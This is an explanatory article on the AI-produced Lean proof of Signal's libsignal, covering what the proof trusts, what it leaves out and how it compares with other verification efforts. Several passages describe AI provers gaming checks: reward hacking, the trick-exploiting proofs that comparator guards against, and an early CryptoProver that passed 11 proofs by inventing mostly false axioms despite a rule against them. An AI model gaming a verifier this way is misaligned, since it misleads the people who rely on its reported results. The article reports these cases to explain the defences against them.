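The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* distinguishes honest proofs, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which are designed to mislead the user or exploit a bug. It groups unreviewed AI-generated proofs with the malicious ones. Even without bad intentions, an agent that has learned to do whatever makes a check succeed may come across one of these tricks and use it.

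For such proofs, the manual recommends a tool called comparator. The user supplies a trusted file with the statement and an untrusted file with the proof. Comparator checks that both contain the same statement, that the proof uses only permitted axioms, and that the kernel accepts it.

| Flaw | What catches it | Reported for the Signal project |
|---|---|---|
| Unfinished proof | List of axioms | Not reported |
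| Added axiom | List of axioms | Not reported |
| Misleading definition | People who read the specification | Human experts reviewed every specification |
| Altered theorem | Comparison with the approved statement | Part of gatekeeping |
| Skipped kernel check | Running the kernel again | Acceptance required a kernel check |

The lack of reporting on axioms probably reflects how little detail the press gave, since a project with a gatekeeping stage would be careless to ignore them. DeepMind's agents also audited the finished proof and flagged about 1% of the codebase for human review. The proofs are public, so anyone who can build them can list the axioms behind each theorem with one command.

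### Rechecking millions of lines

Building a project of this size requires a powerful computer. Xena reports that an attempt to compile Anthropic's 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem soon ran out of memory. The build succeeded on a machine lent by Anthropic, with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. DeepMind's proof has half as many lines, though line count is only a rough guide to the memory a build needs. Xena also describes running the code in a sandbox, an isolated environment, because Lean files can run programs during a build and AI-written code could in theory delete a user's files.

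Someone who rechecks the proofs may want more than one kernel, since developers had to fix several bugs in Lean's official one in August 2026. According to *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026), AI agents are very good at finding such vulnerabilities. A new command, `lake check --paranoid`, therefore rechecks a project with the official kernel and four others. Claude models wrote one of the four, con-leche, under close human supervision, and also proved it consistent, meaning it can never accept a proof of a contradiction if set theory is consistent and the program runs as written. Rechecking with con-leche gives good but incomplete assurance, since the official kernel checked con-leche's own proof.

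Con-leche can check the 2.5 million lines of Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library, in about 100 seconds. De Moura writes that the current way of using external kernels does not scale to projects such as Anthropic's and some larger ones. DeepMind's proof is between Mathlib and those projects in size, and press reports do not mention whether anyone has checked it with a second kernel.

### Computing cost and other software

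DeepMind has not disclosed what the agents' work cost, according to Antipov, and has not announced a commercial version of AlphaProof Code. *DeepMind AI formally verifies Signal's encryption code* reports that Google told *Wired* the approach is computationally demanding. Without a figure, outsiders cannot tell how much of the saving in human labour was offset by spending on computing.

Chaudhuri and colleagues write that their results suggest AI can make formal verification, long too expensive for most software, practical for real-world systems. Chaudhuri was more cautious when speaking to the press, saying there was "a long distance to go" before the method could cover all the world's software. Verifying one 560-kilobyte program took four weeks, which is fast enough to make verification realistic for a small, critical component such as an encryption library. But at the same rate of 46 lines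 per instruction, a program a hundred times as large would need 650 million lines of proof, and Lean's tools already work poorly on far smaller proofs.

Faster computers and better agents could reduce that problem, but they would not supply the specifications. Signal was easier to specify because its designers had published detailed descriptions of the protocol, and cryptographers had spent a decade working out what "secure" should mean for it. For a word processor or a web browser, people would first have to agree on what the program must never do, and then review the definitions that express it.

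## What has to be trusted and what the proof leaves out

The trusted computing base of a proof is everything the proof does not check but that must be right for the result to hold. Chaudhuri and colleagues count about 26,000 trusted lines of Lean, which contain the specifications and the model of the AArch64 processor. The base also includes Lean's kernel and the hardware.

Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, show why these parts need attention even when the proofs are flawless. In their example, Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, had Claude Opus 5.5 formalise a piece of Anthropic's software in Lean. A couple of short prompts led to 16 proposed code changes that fixed real bugs. Tolmach and Klaus welcome this result but say such a run doesn't settle whether the code is correct, because a checked proof covers only its own model and specification. If the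 AI misdescribes the software in Lean, the proofs apply only to that description.

DeepMind's proofs start from the bytes of the compiled program, so nobody has to trust the Rust compiler or a translation of Rust into Lean. People still have to trust the model of the processor and the statements of the security properties.

### What happens if a trusted part is wrong

Roughly 18,000 of the trusted lines are specifications. The main danger there is a theorem that is too weak, because its proof will still succeed and users will have less protection than they think.

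A common textbook definition of authenticity allows replay attacks. It requires only that if Bob's phone accepts a message as Alice's, then Alice's phone sent it. Suppose Alice sends "Transfer another £500" once, and an attacker records the packet and delivers it five times. Bob's phone could accept all five copies without violating the definition, because Alice did send that message. A stronger definition requires Alice's phone to have sent the message once for each time Bob's phone accepts it. Signal's design blocks such replays because Bob's phone deletes each message key after use, but a program that kept the keys could still satisfy the weaker definition.

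The processor model takes up the other 8,000 lines. If one of its rules is wrong, the theorem could fail to apply to real chips. For example, an Arm processor that divides a whole number by zero gives 0 and carries on, while an x86 processor interrupts the program. If a model of AArch64 used the x86 rule, a proof could ignore whatever the program does after a division by zero, even though a real Arm chip would run that code. Tests that compare the model with a real chip can catch such mistakes, but only for the cases they try.

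A soundness bug in Lean's kernel, like those developers fixed in August 2026, would let the kernel accept a proof of a false statement. In principle, one such bug is enough to prove anything, but it would undermine the Signal result only if the agents' proof used it. A proof written in good faith is unlikely to do so. But sceptics, according to Xena, worry about reward hacking, where an AI system finds a way to pass the check without doing the task.

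The best defence is to check the proof again with kernels unlikely to share a bug. The proof that the kernel con-leche is consistent does not cover the Lean compiler and runtime used to compile and run it. Joachim Breitner of the Lean FRO therefore used AI to translate con-leche into a Rust kernel, con-ron, and used a tool called Aeneas to prove that con-ron follows the same checking algorithm. A bug in Lean's compiler could make con-leche give a wrong result, but de Moura considers it very unlikely that Rust's compiler has the same bug.

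The hardware has to be trusted both when the proof is checked and when Signal runs. An error in the computer that runs the kernel could make it accept an invalid proof, but a second run on another machine would probably expose the mistake. Errors in the device that runs Signal are harder to rule out. In 1994, the mathematician Thomas Nicely found that Intel's Pentium processor gave wrong answers to some divisions. Attackers can also cause errors deliberately. In 2014, researchers showed that a program can flip bits in some memory chips by repeatedly reading neighbouring rows. In a textbook processor model, memory changes only when an instruction writes to it, so a proof about instructions in that model would not cover such an attack.

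The harness also relies on Linux for memory and files. If Linux let another program write to the harness's memory, an attacker could alter a session, and the verified instructions would still run correctly but on the altered data.

### Human review and the 1% figure

According to the passage of DeepMind's announcement that Schneier quotes, human experts read every specification in the project's Lean code, and once the proofs existed, agents audited them and marked the areas that needed a second look by a person. These areas made up about 1% of the total, but the sources differ on what the total is.

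| Source | What the 1% is a share of |
|---|---|
| DeepMind's announcement, as quoted by Schneier | The codebase |
| EconoTimes | The codebase |
| VPNLab | The 6.5 million lines of proof |
| Newzroom dot Africa | The codebase in one passage, "issues" in another |

"Codebase" could mean the project's Lean files or Signal's compiled code. One percent would be about 65,000 lines of Lean or 1,400 machine instructions. The announcement says Lean automatically checks the rest, which suggests that "codebase" means the Lean files.

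None of these figures matches the 26,000 lines that people have to trust, which are about 0.4% of 6.5 million. Those lines have to be right whether or not the agents flagged them. If the agents flagged 65,000 lines, that is two and a half times the number of trusted lines, so most of the flagged lines must have been in parts that the kernel checks anyway.

DeepMind's remark about Lean checking the rest is true only of proofs, because Lean doesn't check whether a definition is correct. If the agents failed to flag a bad definition, only the experts who reviewed every specification could catch it.

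That review was a lot of work. If the project's five people had divided the roughly 26,000 trusted lines equally over 20 working days, each would have read about 260 lines a day on top of their other work. Reading that much is feasible, but judging a formal definition takes much longer than reading it, and people who know what a definition is supposed to mean can easily miss that it means something else. Outside cryptographers would therefore add more assurance by reviewing the published specifications than by running the kernel again.

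### The test with two old bugs

DeepMind's team also tested the system on code known to be insecure, by restoring two long-fixed Signal bugs in isolated test builds. According to Antipov, one bug made the program save an insecure session state, and the other broke the check of a public key on reconnecting. EconoTimes reports that, for each bug, AlphaProof Code produced a machine-checked proof that the program violated a symbolic security theorem. The published accounts do not name the two theorems.

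*Wired*'s account, which Schneier quotes, is less exact. It reports that the system identified the bugs and showed that the protocol "could not be formally verified". This could mean that the agents tried and failed to prove the buggy versions secure. That would be much weaker evidence, because an agent can fail to prove a true statement if it runs out of time or misses an idea.

Proving that a property fails means proving the opposite statement. A textbook example uses the midpoint function, which adds two 64-bit numbers and halves the result. Without a precondition to keep the sum small, the claim that it always works is false, and Lean can confirm this:

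```lean
theorem midpoint_fails :
    ¬ ∀ a b : Nat, (a + b) % 2^64 / 2 = (a + b) / 2 := by
  intro h
  have bad := h (2^64 - 1) 1
  simp at bad
```

- `¬` means "not", so the theorem states that the equation does not hold for all `a` and `b`.
- `intro h` assumes, for the sake of argument, that the equation does always hold.
- `have bad` applies that assumption to the numbers 2<sup>64</sup> − 1 and 1.
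- `simp` works out both sides. The left is 0 and the right is 2<sup>63</sup>, so the assumption leads to a contradiction.

The original claim has no valid proof unless Lean's logic is inconsistent, so a better prover would not have succeeded either.

A counterexample to a security theorem is an attack, such as a series of messages and thefts after which the attacker knows a secret. The symbolic model is well suited to proving that an attack exists. Its attacker can do less than a real one, which makes the result stronger because a real attacker can usually follow the same steps. The same limit is the model's main weakness, and it matters when a theorem states that no attack exists.

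The test shows that the symbolic theorems are not empty. A theorem that every program satisfies would have held for the buggy builds too.

But two bugs are a small sample. Suppose the specifications could detect only half of all serious bugs. If the team had picked two at random, they would still have had a one in four chance of detecting both:

½ × ½ = ¼

Even if the specifications could detect only 23% of serious bugs, the chance of catching both bugs in a random sample of two would be slightly more than 5%. The team's sample was also not random, because the team chose bugs that people had already found and understood. Unforeseen bugs may violate properties that nobody has thought to specify.

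Both bugs also violated symbolic theorems, so the test provides less evidence about the computational definitions of confidentiality, authenticity and recovery after a theft. A more thorough test would make hundreds of small changes to the program, such as removing a check or swapping two keys, and count how many of the harmful ones break a theorem. Software engineers call this mutation testing and use it to find gaps in ordinary test suites.

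### Dependence on the primitives

The proofs assume that Signal's primitives are secure and that the code implementing them computes the right functions. If one of these assumptions failed, the theorems would still be true, but some would no longer show that Signal is secure. The table gives the likely consequences of a broken primitive, based on the protocol's design rather than taken from DeepMind's paper.

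| If attackers could break… | Then… |
|---|---|
| Diffie-Hellman on elliptic curves | The computational theorems would give no useful limit on an attacker's success. ML-KEM might still protect messages, but the project has no computational theorem for that case. |
| ML-KEM | The theorem about a future quantum attacker would no longer apply. The protection against ordinary computers should survive, because it can rest on Diffie-Hellman alone. |
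| The signature scheme | A malicious server could give Alice its own prekeys in Bob's name. If it later stole Bob's identity key, it could compute the session's secret. |
| The key derivation function | Both halves of the Triple Ratchet would be at risk, because all their keys come from it. |
| The message encryption | Attackers could read or forge messages without stealing any keys. |

Primitives sometimes fail suddenly. In 2022, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru broke SIKE, a post-quantum key encapsulation mechanism that had reached the fourth round of the US government's selection process for new standards. Their attack took about an hour on an ordinary computer. A symbolic proof about a protocol built on SIKE would have remained valid after the attack, but it would have been useless as evidence that the protocol was secure. The attack does not apply to ML-KEM, which relies on a different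 mathematical problem.

A protocol may also remain secure when one of its primitives has a flaw, because its proof relies on only some of the primitive's properties. In 2017, researchers at Google and the Dutch institute CWI made two different files with the same hash under SHA-1, an old hash function. This was a serious problem for digital signatures, which rely on different files having different hashes. It did not break HMAC with SHA-1, because HMAC also uses a secret key and does not rely on that property. To determine how a new attack affects Signal, cryptographers would have to compare it with the exact assumption in each theorem.

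### Key generation

The project's proof leaves out the code that generates keys, although every security theorem requires keys that an attacker cannot predict. *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (2026) cites a well-known case in which keys became predictable. In 2006, a developer of Debian, a version of Linux, removed some code from the encryption library OpenSSL because it caused warnings in an analysis tool. That code had supplied nearly all the randomness. The rest came mainly from the number that Linux assigns to each running program, which had at most 32,768 possible values.

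For each type and size of key, an attacker could therefore compute all the likely private keys in advance, then look up a victim's key. Debian published a fix in May 2008, more than a year and a half after the mistake. Few users could have noticed the problem, since the programs encrypted and decrypted normally.

A flaw like this in Signal would have the same effect. The two phones would agree on keys and exchange messages as usual, and the verified instructions would do exactly what the specification requires. DeepMind's theorems would still be true, but their assumption about the keys would be false.

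The omission matters after the handshake too, because a session cannot recover from a theft if the thief can predict each new ratchet key.

### Timing and other side channels

DeepMind's proofs do not cover side channels, such as leaks through a program's running time or power use.

A textbook example, not taken from Signal's code, is a program that checks a 16-byte authentication code. It compares the received code with the correct one byte by byte and stops at the first difference, so the check takes longer when more bytes match. An attacker who can measure tiny differences in time can try all 256 values for the first byte, keep the one that takes longest, and move on to the second. Finding all 16 bytes takes at most 16 × 256 = 4,096 guesses, plus repeated measurements to filter out noise. Without the timing information, the attacker would have to search 2<sup>128</sup> possibilities.

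The usual fix is to compare all 16 bytes every time and report the result only at the end. The original and fixed versions accept and reject exactly the same codes, so any theorem about the program's output is true of both or of neither. A processor model with registers, flags and memory but no clock also leaves out the difference in running time.

Cryptographers call code constant-time if its running time does not depend on secrets. Machine code is a good place to look for timing leaks, because an optimising compiler can add a shortcut that the programmer avoided. A future project could prove constant-time behaviour with a method like that of Mazzucato and colleagues, but the proofs would also need a reliable description of which instructions vary in running time on a given chip.

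The timing of Signal's traffic can also reveal information about users, even if their keys stay secret. The VPNLab editorial team reported in September 2026 that delivery receipts in WhatsApp and Signal can reveal a user's daily routine to anyone who has their phone number. The properties reported for DeepMind's proofs cover the content and origin of messages and the secrecy of keys, not who is online or when.

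### Group chats and linked devices

VPNLab reports that DeepMind's researchers left group messaging for future work. In Signal's design, each group member creates a "sender key" and sends it to the others through one-to-one sessions. The member's phone then encrypts each message only once, with a key derived from the sender key, and everyone else can decrypt it.

The results about one-to-one sessions are relevant to how sender keys travel, but not to how phones use them afterwards. Groups also need different theorems, such as one showing that someone who leaves a group cannot read later messages, a requirement that does not arise between two people. Recovery from theft also differs. A sender key has no Diffie-Hellman ratchet of its own, so a thief who copies one can read that member's later group messages until the member's phone replaces it.

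The proofs also assume that each person uses a single device. Attackers can abuse the feature that links more devices to an account. Antipov points to an attack that links a stranger's device to a protected chat without breaking any cryptography. If an attacker links a device to Bob's account, Alice's phone will encrypt a copy of each message for it, just as it would for Bob's laptop, so the attacker will receive the messages even if the encryption is implemented perfectly.

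Antipov also reports that Signal introduced automatic key verification in August 2026 to make it harder for an attacker to pose as someone's contact. DeepMind's theorems assume the identity keys are real, and AlphaProof Code did not examine how well the new feature works in the finished app.

### Signal's apps and WhatsApp

DeepMind's team did not verify the Android or iOS app. According to VPNLab, the team expects the results to carry over only if the apps run the protocol code unchanged. That expectation is reasonable for libsignal's logic, such as which keys it combines and when it deletes them, but it has not been proved for the apps.

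The apps also store chat history, show notifications and make backups, none of which the harness does. A bug in any of these functions could expose a message that libsignal had encrypted correctly. Malware on the phone could also expose messages by reading them on the screen.

The proofs don't protect someone whose phone an attacker already controls. Encryption still stops anyone who can only watch the network, and an attacker who has to break into individual phones can monitor far fewer people. JG6, a reader of Schneier's blog, was therefore right about the limit but went too far in commenting that encryption without security on the device itself is "worse than nothing".

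The proofs are about Signal's libsignal code, not WhatsApp's software, so they would still hold if WhatsApp's code contained a mistake. WhatsApp adopted the Signal protocol years ago, and the technology site 9to5Mac ran the headline "Google DeepMind analysis proves Signal and WhatsApp encryption is secure". VPNLab disagrees with the headline because the proofs don't cover WhatsApp's code.

Antipov mentions an independent 2026 study that found differences between libsignal and the implementation in WhatsApp Web. The design-level theorems could still be useful to WhatsApp's developers where WhatsApp's protocol matches Signal's. To get a result like DeepMind's, they would also need to write a specification of their own program and prove that its compiled code meets it.

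## Other efforts to verify Signal and the claim to be first

Chaudhuri and colleagues claim to be the first to prove "protocol-level security guarantees" for a widely used implementation whose code they left unmodified. Each qualifier narrows the claim. "Protocol-level" means the theorems cover security against an attacker, such as forward secrecy, and not just correct output. "Unmodified" excludes code that researchers wrote or simplified to make a proof possible, and "widely used" excludes research prototypes.

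Press versions of the claim were broader. *DeepMind AI formally verifies Signal's encryption code* attributes to DeepMind the claim that nobody had formally verified an implementation of a widely deployed cryptographic protocol by any method. *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol* (Ferreira, 2026) presents the result as a proof of the protocol itself, but researchers have been proving properties of Signal's protocol since 2016.

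The "by any method" version of the claim is hard to defend. In 2018, engineers at Amazon and the verification company Galois published proofs about s2n, a library that many Amazon services use for TLS, the protocol that secures web connections. The proofs covered some of the cryptographic code and the order of steps in the handshake. They did not show that an attacker can't read the traffic, so they don't conflict with the paper's own claim. Lennart Beringer and colleagues also came close in 2015, when they connected a security theorem to OpenSSL's code for HMAC and, through the verified compiler CompCert, to machine code, but HMAC is a primitive rather than a protocol.

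The paper's narrower claim holds up well against earlier work on Signal. The closest challenge comes from a project on other protocols, CryptoBap.

### Proofs about the design

Most proofs about Signal's design use one of a few automatic tools. ProVerif and Tamarin work with symbolic models, and CryptoVerif with computational ones. A researcher describes the protocol and the attacker in the tool's language, and the tool looks for a proof. Nadim Kobeissi, the founder of Symbolic Software, analysed a model of Signal with ProVerif in 2016.

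A fuller model can make the search too slow to finish, so every model leaves something out. Said and Morio compare several:

- Cohn-Gordon and colleagues analysed the Double Ratchet between two devices in the computational model. They proved forward secrecy, post-compromise security and that session keys look random, but left out how Signal manages several sessions.
- Cremers and colleagues included session management and left out the handshake. They proved that a single session recovers from a theft of keys and found that a whole conversation may not.
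- Bhargavan and colleagues analysed PQXDH without the ratchets. They proved authentication and secrecy of the session key, including against an attacker who gets a quantum computer after the handshake.
- Linker and colleagues combined the older handshake with the Double Ratchet and proved that messages stay secret after certain leaks, provided they arrive in order.

So DeepMind's theorem about a future quantum attacker is new in its connection to the compiled code, not in the kind of fact it establishes about the handshake's design.

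The earlier work on SPQR, the post-quantum ratchet, goes further than DeepMind's. DeepMind's agents proved only that adding SPQR does not make the Double Ratchet weaker. According to Connell and Schmidt, Signal and its academic partners proved in a Eurocrypt 2025 paper that the Triple Ratchet's high-level design also provides post-quantum security. Signal's engineers then implemented about a dozen candidate designs, modelling them in ProVerif as they went so they could drop or repair a design before settling on it.

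Press reports do not name the earlier Signal proofs that DeepMind built on. Its team must have studied some of them closely to find the errors in academic analysis of the Double Ratchet.

A positive result from a tool can also mean less than a proof. Symbolic Software got its teaching tool, Verifpal, to finish analysing three Signal messages partly by capping the search. When Verifpal tests substitutions for two values at once, it skips any pair with more than 20,000 combinations, so a "pass" means that it found no attack within those limits. Three decryption steps in the Signal model also mistakenly lacked the mark that makes a participant stop when decryption fails, which hid authentication failures until Symbolic Software corrected the model.

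### Comparing the running apps with a model

A proof about a design applies to an app only if the app follows the design. Said and Morio, with two colleagues at the German research centre CISPA, tested this for Signal Desktop and WhatsApp Web with a monitoring tool called SpecMon. For Signal, they proceeded in four steps:

1. They changed libsignal so that it logs each cryptographic operation with its inputs and its result. They also logged the packets that the app sent and received.
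2. They wrote a model of the protocol as a list of rules. For example, a rule might allow the app to compute a session key only after it has checked the signatures on the other person's prekeys.
3. SpecMon compared the log with the rules, one event at a time, and reported any event that no rule allowed.
4. They used Tamarin to prove security properties of the model.

A theorem about SpecMon connects the last two steps. If SpecMon accepts a log, the app's run corresponds to a run of the model, so the properties proved in Tamarin apply to the app's run. The theorem assumes that the log is complete and that the cryptographic primitives are perfect.

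In the main test of Signal Desktop, the app sent or received 995 messages or similar items. SpecMon checked the 17,393 events from the log and accepted them all. In Tamarin, the researchers proved authentication and the secrecy of the first root key, even against an attacker who breaks Diffie-Hellman after the handshake. They did not prove forward secrecy for individual messages.

The team also planted faults. SpecMon detected when the app skipped the signature check on prekeys, reused an old ratchet key, or sent a secret key in an extra packet. It did not detect the same key hidden in the text of a chat message, because the model allows a message to contain any text.

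Unlike DeepMind's, this work covers the behaviour of a real app with its own database and session management. But it combines a proof about the design with a test of the code. The test would miss a bug that appears only after an unusual series of messages unless that series occurred during monitoring, whereas a proof about the code has to cover every series.

For WhatsApp Web, which is closed-source, the researchers intercepted functions in the browser and derived a model from the logs. The version they studied, from November 2025, had no post-quantum protection in its handshake. DeepMind's theorem about a future quantum attacker would therefore not apply to that version, even if its code had no bugs.

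### Proofs about source code

Some researchers connected security proofs to source code long before DeepMind did, by writing new code for the purpose. Kobeissi and colleagues wrote a version of Signal in a restricted form of TypeScript from which they could derive models for proof tools. Their version left out the symmetric-key ratchet and allowed only one session at a time. In a doctoral thesis, Beurdouche describes LibSignal\*, a verified implementation of Signal for web browsers. Beurdouche calls its connection to a ProVerif model "a weak syntactic argument", which roughly means that the code and the model closely resemble each other. Few people ever relied on either program for their messages, so neither meets DeepMind's condition of wide use.

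Signal's own engineers have verified code that they ship. They wrote SPQR in Rust and use a tool called hax to translate it into F\*, another proof language. The proofs show that the code never crashes because an internal check fails and that some core functions compute the right results. According to Bhargavan (2025), in *Helping Secure Signal's Post-Quantum Transition*, the proofs cover only the core of the new code. They also don't cover what an attacker can learn, which Signal's engineers model separately in ProVerif. The engineers wrote the Rust code to resemble that model so that people can compare the two. DeepMind's project replaced this comparison by eye with a proof.

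#### How Aeneas turns Rust into Lean

Aeneas is a tool that translates Rust into Lean. *Klaus, Conejero and Tolmach* used it on cryptographic code for the Ethereum blockchain, and Klaus, Conejero and Tolmach (2026), in *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers*, explain how it works. A companion tool, Charon, first converts the Rust code into a simpler intermediate language. Aeneas then turns each Rust function into a Lean function. For the midpoint function from earlier sections, the result would look roughly like this textbook version:

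```lean
def midpoint (a b : U64) : Result U64 := do
  let s ← a + b
  s / 2#u64
```

- `Result U64` means that the function returns either a 64-bit number or a failure. One kind of failure stands for a crash and another for a program that never finishes.
- `let s ← a + b` adds the numbers. If the sum does not fit into 64 bits, the whole function fails at this point.
- The last line halves the sum.

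The Lean version has no registers or addresses, which makes proofs about it much shorter than proofs about machine instructions. Aeneas can leave them out because Rust's compiler rejects ordinary code in which two parts of a program could interfere with each other's data. The method Klaus and colleagues describe does not cover `unsafe` blocks.

The Lean version also differs from the optimised build of the program, in which a sum that is too large wraps around and the function continues. A proof that the sum always fits would show that the two versions agree.

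Aeneas cannot translate every Rust function. When it failed, Klaus and colleagues sometimes improved the tool and sometimes rewrote the function so that Aeneas could translate it. After a rewrite, the theorem applies to the new function, and someone still has to check that it behaves the same as the original. The condition "unmodified" is therefore hard for a proof about source code to meet.

#### Signal Shot

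The plan of Signal Shot, which Signal and its partners announced in April 2026, is to translate Signal's Rust code with Aeneas and then prove it correct with the help of AI, according to de Moura (2026), in *Why Lean?*. Tegmark (2026), in *Open tools and standards for scaling software verification*, sets out the stages:

| Stage | Work |
|---|---|
| 1A | Model the protocols and the attacker in Lean, and prove security properties of PQXDH, the Double Ratchet, SPQR and other parts |
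| 1B | Translate four of Signal's Rust packages with Aeneas, including libsignal-protocol and spqr, and prove that individual functions are correct |
| 2 | Connect the proofs about protocols with the proofs about functions |
| 3A | Cover session management |
| 3B | Cover the combination of the protocols |

Stage 2 is the source-code counterpart of what DeepMind announced in November. In April, Signal Shot was still far from reaching Stage 2. In his slides, Tegmark asked volunteers to supply specifications and proofs for basic functions, such as those for addresses in libsignal and arithmetic in SPQR. On 4 June, Lean FRO (2026) still described the project as a "public moonshot" and listed the tools it would use.

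DeepMind's result doesn't make Signal Shot redundant. Cryspen's *Software Verification in Lean* (2026) describes the challenge as verifying both the protocol and the Signal app, a broader target than DeepMind's harness program. People write Signal Shot's specifications, whereas at DeepMind an AI agent drafted them under human guidance. AI agents can write the proofs in both projects, but in Signal Shot people then check that the proofs are readable and easy to maintain, which would be impossible for DeepMind's 6.5 million lines.

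The two projects also share people. Tegmark lists Samuel Schlesinger of Google, who co-wrote DeepMind's paper, among Signal Shot's collaborators. Chaudhuri and Kohli sit on the steering committee of CSLib, a Lean library for computer science that Signal Shot uses.

#### The primitives

DeepMind's proofs assume that the code for primitives is correct. Other teams have been working on that code, but their work doesn't fit directly into DeepMind's chain of proofs.

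*An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* reports that CryptoProver, a system running on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, verified curve25519-dalek, the Rust library that Signal uses for elliptic curves. The verification took 11.4 hours, cost $466.99 and changed no executable code. An earlier verification had taken three people five months. The comparison somewhat favors the AI, because CryptoProver started with specifications of the library's public functions and a collection of trusted mathematical facts, though it wrote everything else the proof needed.

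An early version of CryptoProver reported success on 97.1% of what it had to prove. When the researchers audited the result, they found that 11 proofs relied on axioms the AI had made up, and that all but one of these axioms were false for some inputs. The instructions had forbidden new axioms, but no program enforced the rule. The researchers then added automatic checks, much like DeepMind's gatekeeping stage, that reject such proofs.

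These proofs use Verus, a verification tool for Rust source code. They show that the library's functions compute the right results, but not that a protocol built on them is secure, so they don't contradict DeepMind's claim to be first. They also don't remove DeepMind's assumption about primitives, because DeepMind's theorems concern compiled instructions and use Lean.

Microsoft is using Aeneas and Lean to verify SymCrypt, the cryptographic library in its products. *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026) announced the release of proofs for ML-KEM and the hash function SHA-3. Even for one primitive, working code can differ greatly from the standard. Microsoft Research's *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code* explains that the shipped code is full of bit manipulations and processor-specific optimisations that do not appear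 in the standard.

Signal gets ML-KEM from another library, libcrux, which Bhargavan's company Cryspen develops. Bhargavan described libcrux's ML-KEM code as formally verified, including for correct results. Symbolic Software (2026), a critic of Cryspen, later found that the formal specification had, since its first version in August 2024, described a different function from the one in the US standard. Nobody had noticed because the project's settings made F\* accept the relevant proof without checking it. The code may still be correct, but one part of the evidence for its correctness was missing, even though the project's status page listed that part as verified.

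### Proofs about binaries

CryptoBap, a framework from Nasrabadi's doctoral thesis, verifies security properties of protocols from their machine code, as DeepMind's project does. It runs the program symbolically, using symbols such as *k* in place of actual bytes and following each path the program could take. From these paths it builds a model of the protocol, which ProVerif or CryptoVerif then analyses. Researchers do not have to write the model by hand, so they cannot forget a step that the code contains.

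In 2023, Nasrabadi, Robert Künnemann and Hamed Nemati reported using CryptoBap on TinySSH, a small program for remote logins, and on WireGuard, a protocol for virtual private networks. Because many people use WireGuard, this work is the strongest challenge to DeepMind's claim to be first. How much it weakens the claim depends on how much of the WireGuard code they analyzed and whether they had to change it.

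The two methods differ in what people have to trust. CryptoBap passes its results from one tool to the next, so an error in a translation or in ProVerif could produce a false result. In DeepMind's project, the security theorems and the proofs about instructions are all written in Lean, and one small kernel checks them. DeepMind's theorems also cover recovery after a theft, while the 2023 work dealt with secrecy and authentication. But Nasrabadi's thesis also covers side channels, which DeepMind's proofs leave out.

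In October 2026, Leip announced Zellic's theorem about an x86 Linux program. The theorem specifies how the program behaves but doesn't cover what an attacker can learn from its messages. It resembles the lower half of DeepMind's chain, without a security theorem.

### What each method trusts and what happens after an update

Every formal proof depends on a correct specification and a correct proof checker. The methods differ in what else must be correct and in how they handle code changes and recompilation.

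| Proof about | What else has to be right | If the source code changes | If the same code is compiled again |
|---|---|---|---|
| The design | The programmers' work and the compiler | The proof still holds, but someone has to check that the code still follows the design | Nothing changes in the proof |
| The source code | The translation into the proof language and the compiler | The proofs have to run again and may need repairs | Nothing changes in the proof, but the new output could contain a compiler error |
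| The binary | The models of the processor and the operating system | The code needs a new build, and the proofs may need repairs | The proofs may need repairs if any instruction differs |

Source-code proofs have the best record of keeping up with code changes. Signal's servers repeat the translation and the proofs for SPQR whenever a developer submits new code, and they reject the change if a proof fails. Connell and Schmidt report that the repair is usually small, such as adding a precondition or returning an error when a value is out of range. But the SPQR proofs mostly show that the code doesn't crash. If a change affected a security theorem, repairing the proof could take much more work.

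Libsignal changes often. Said and Morio monitored a version of Signal Desktop from April 2026 with libsignal 0.88.1, while DeepMind's November result is about version 0.105.4. If Signal didn't skip any numbers, that is 17 new versions in about seven months. The Rust compiler also has a new release every six weeks, so the compiled instructions can change even when Signal's code stays the same.

DeepMind's agents needed four weeks for one build, which is too slow to repeat for every release. Adapting an existing proof should be faster, since most functions stay the same from one version to the next. DeepMind has published its proofs, so other teams can try adapting them to a newer libsignal.
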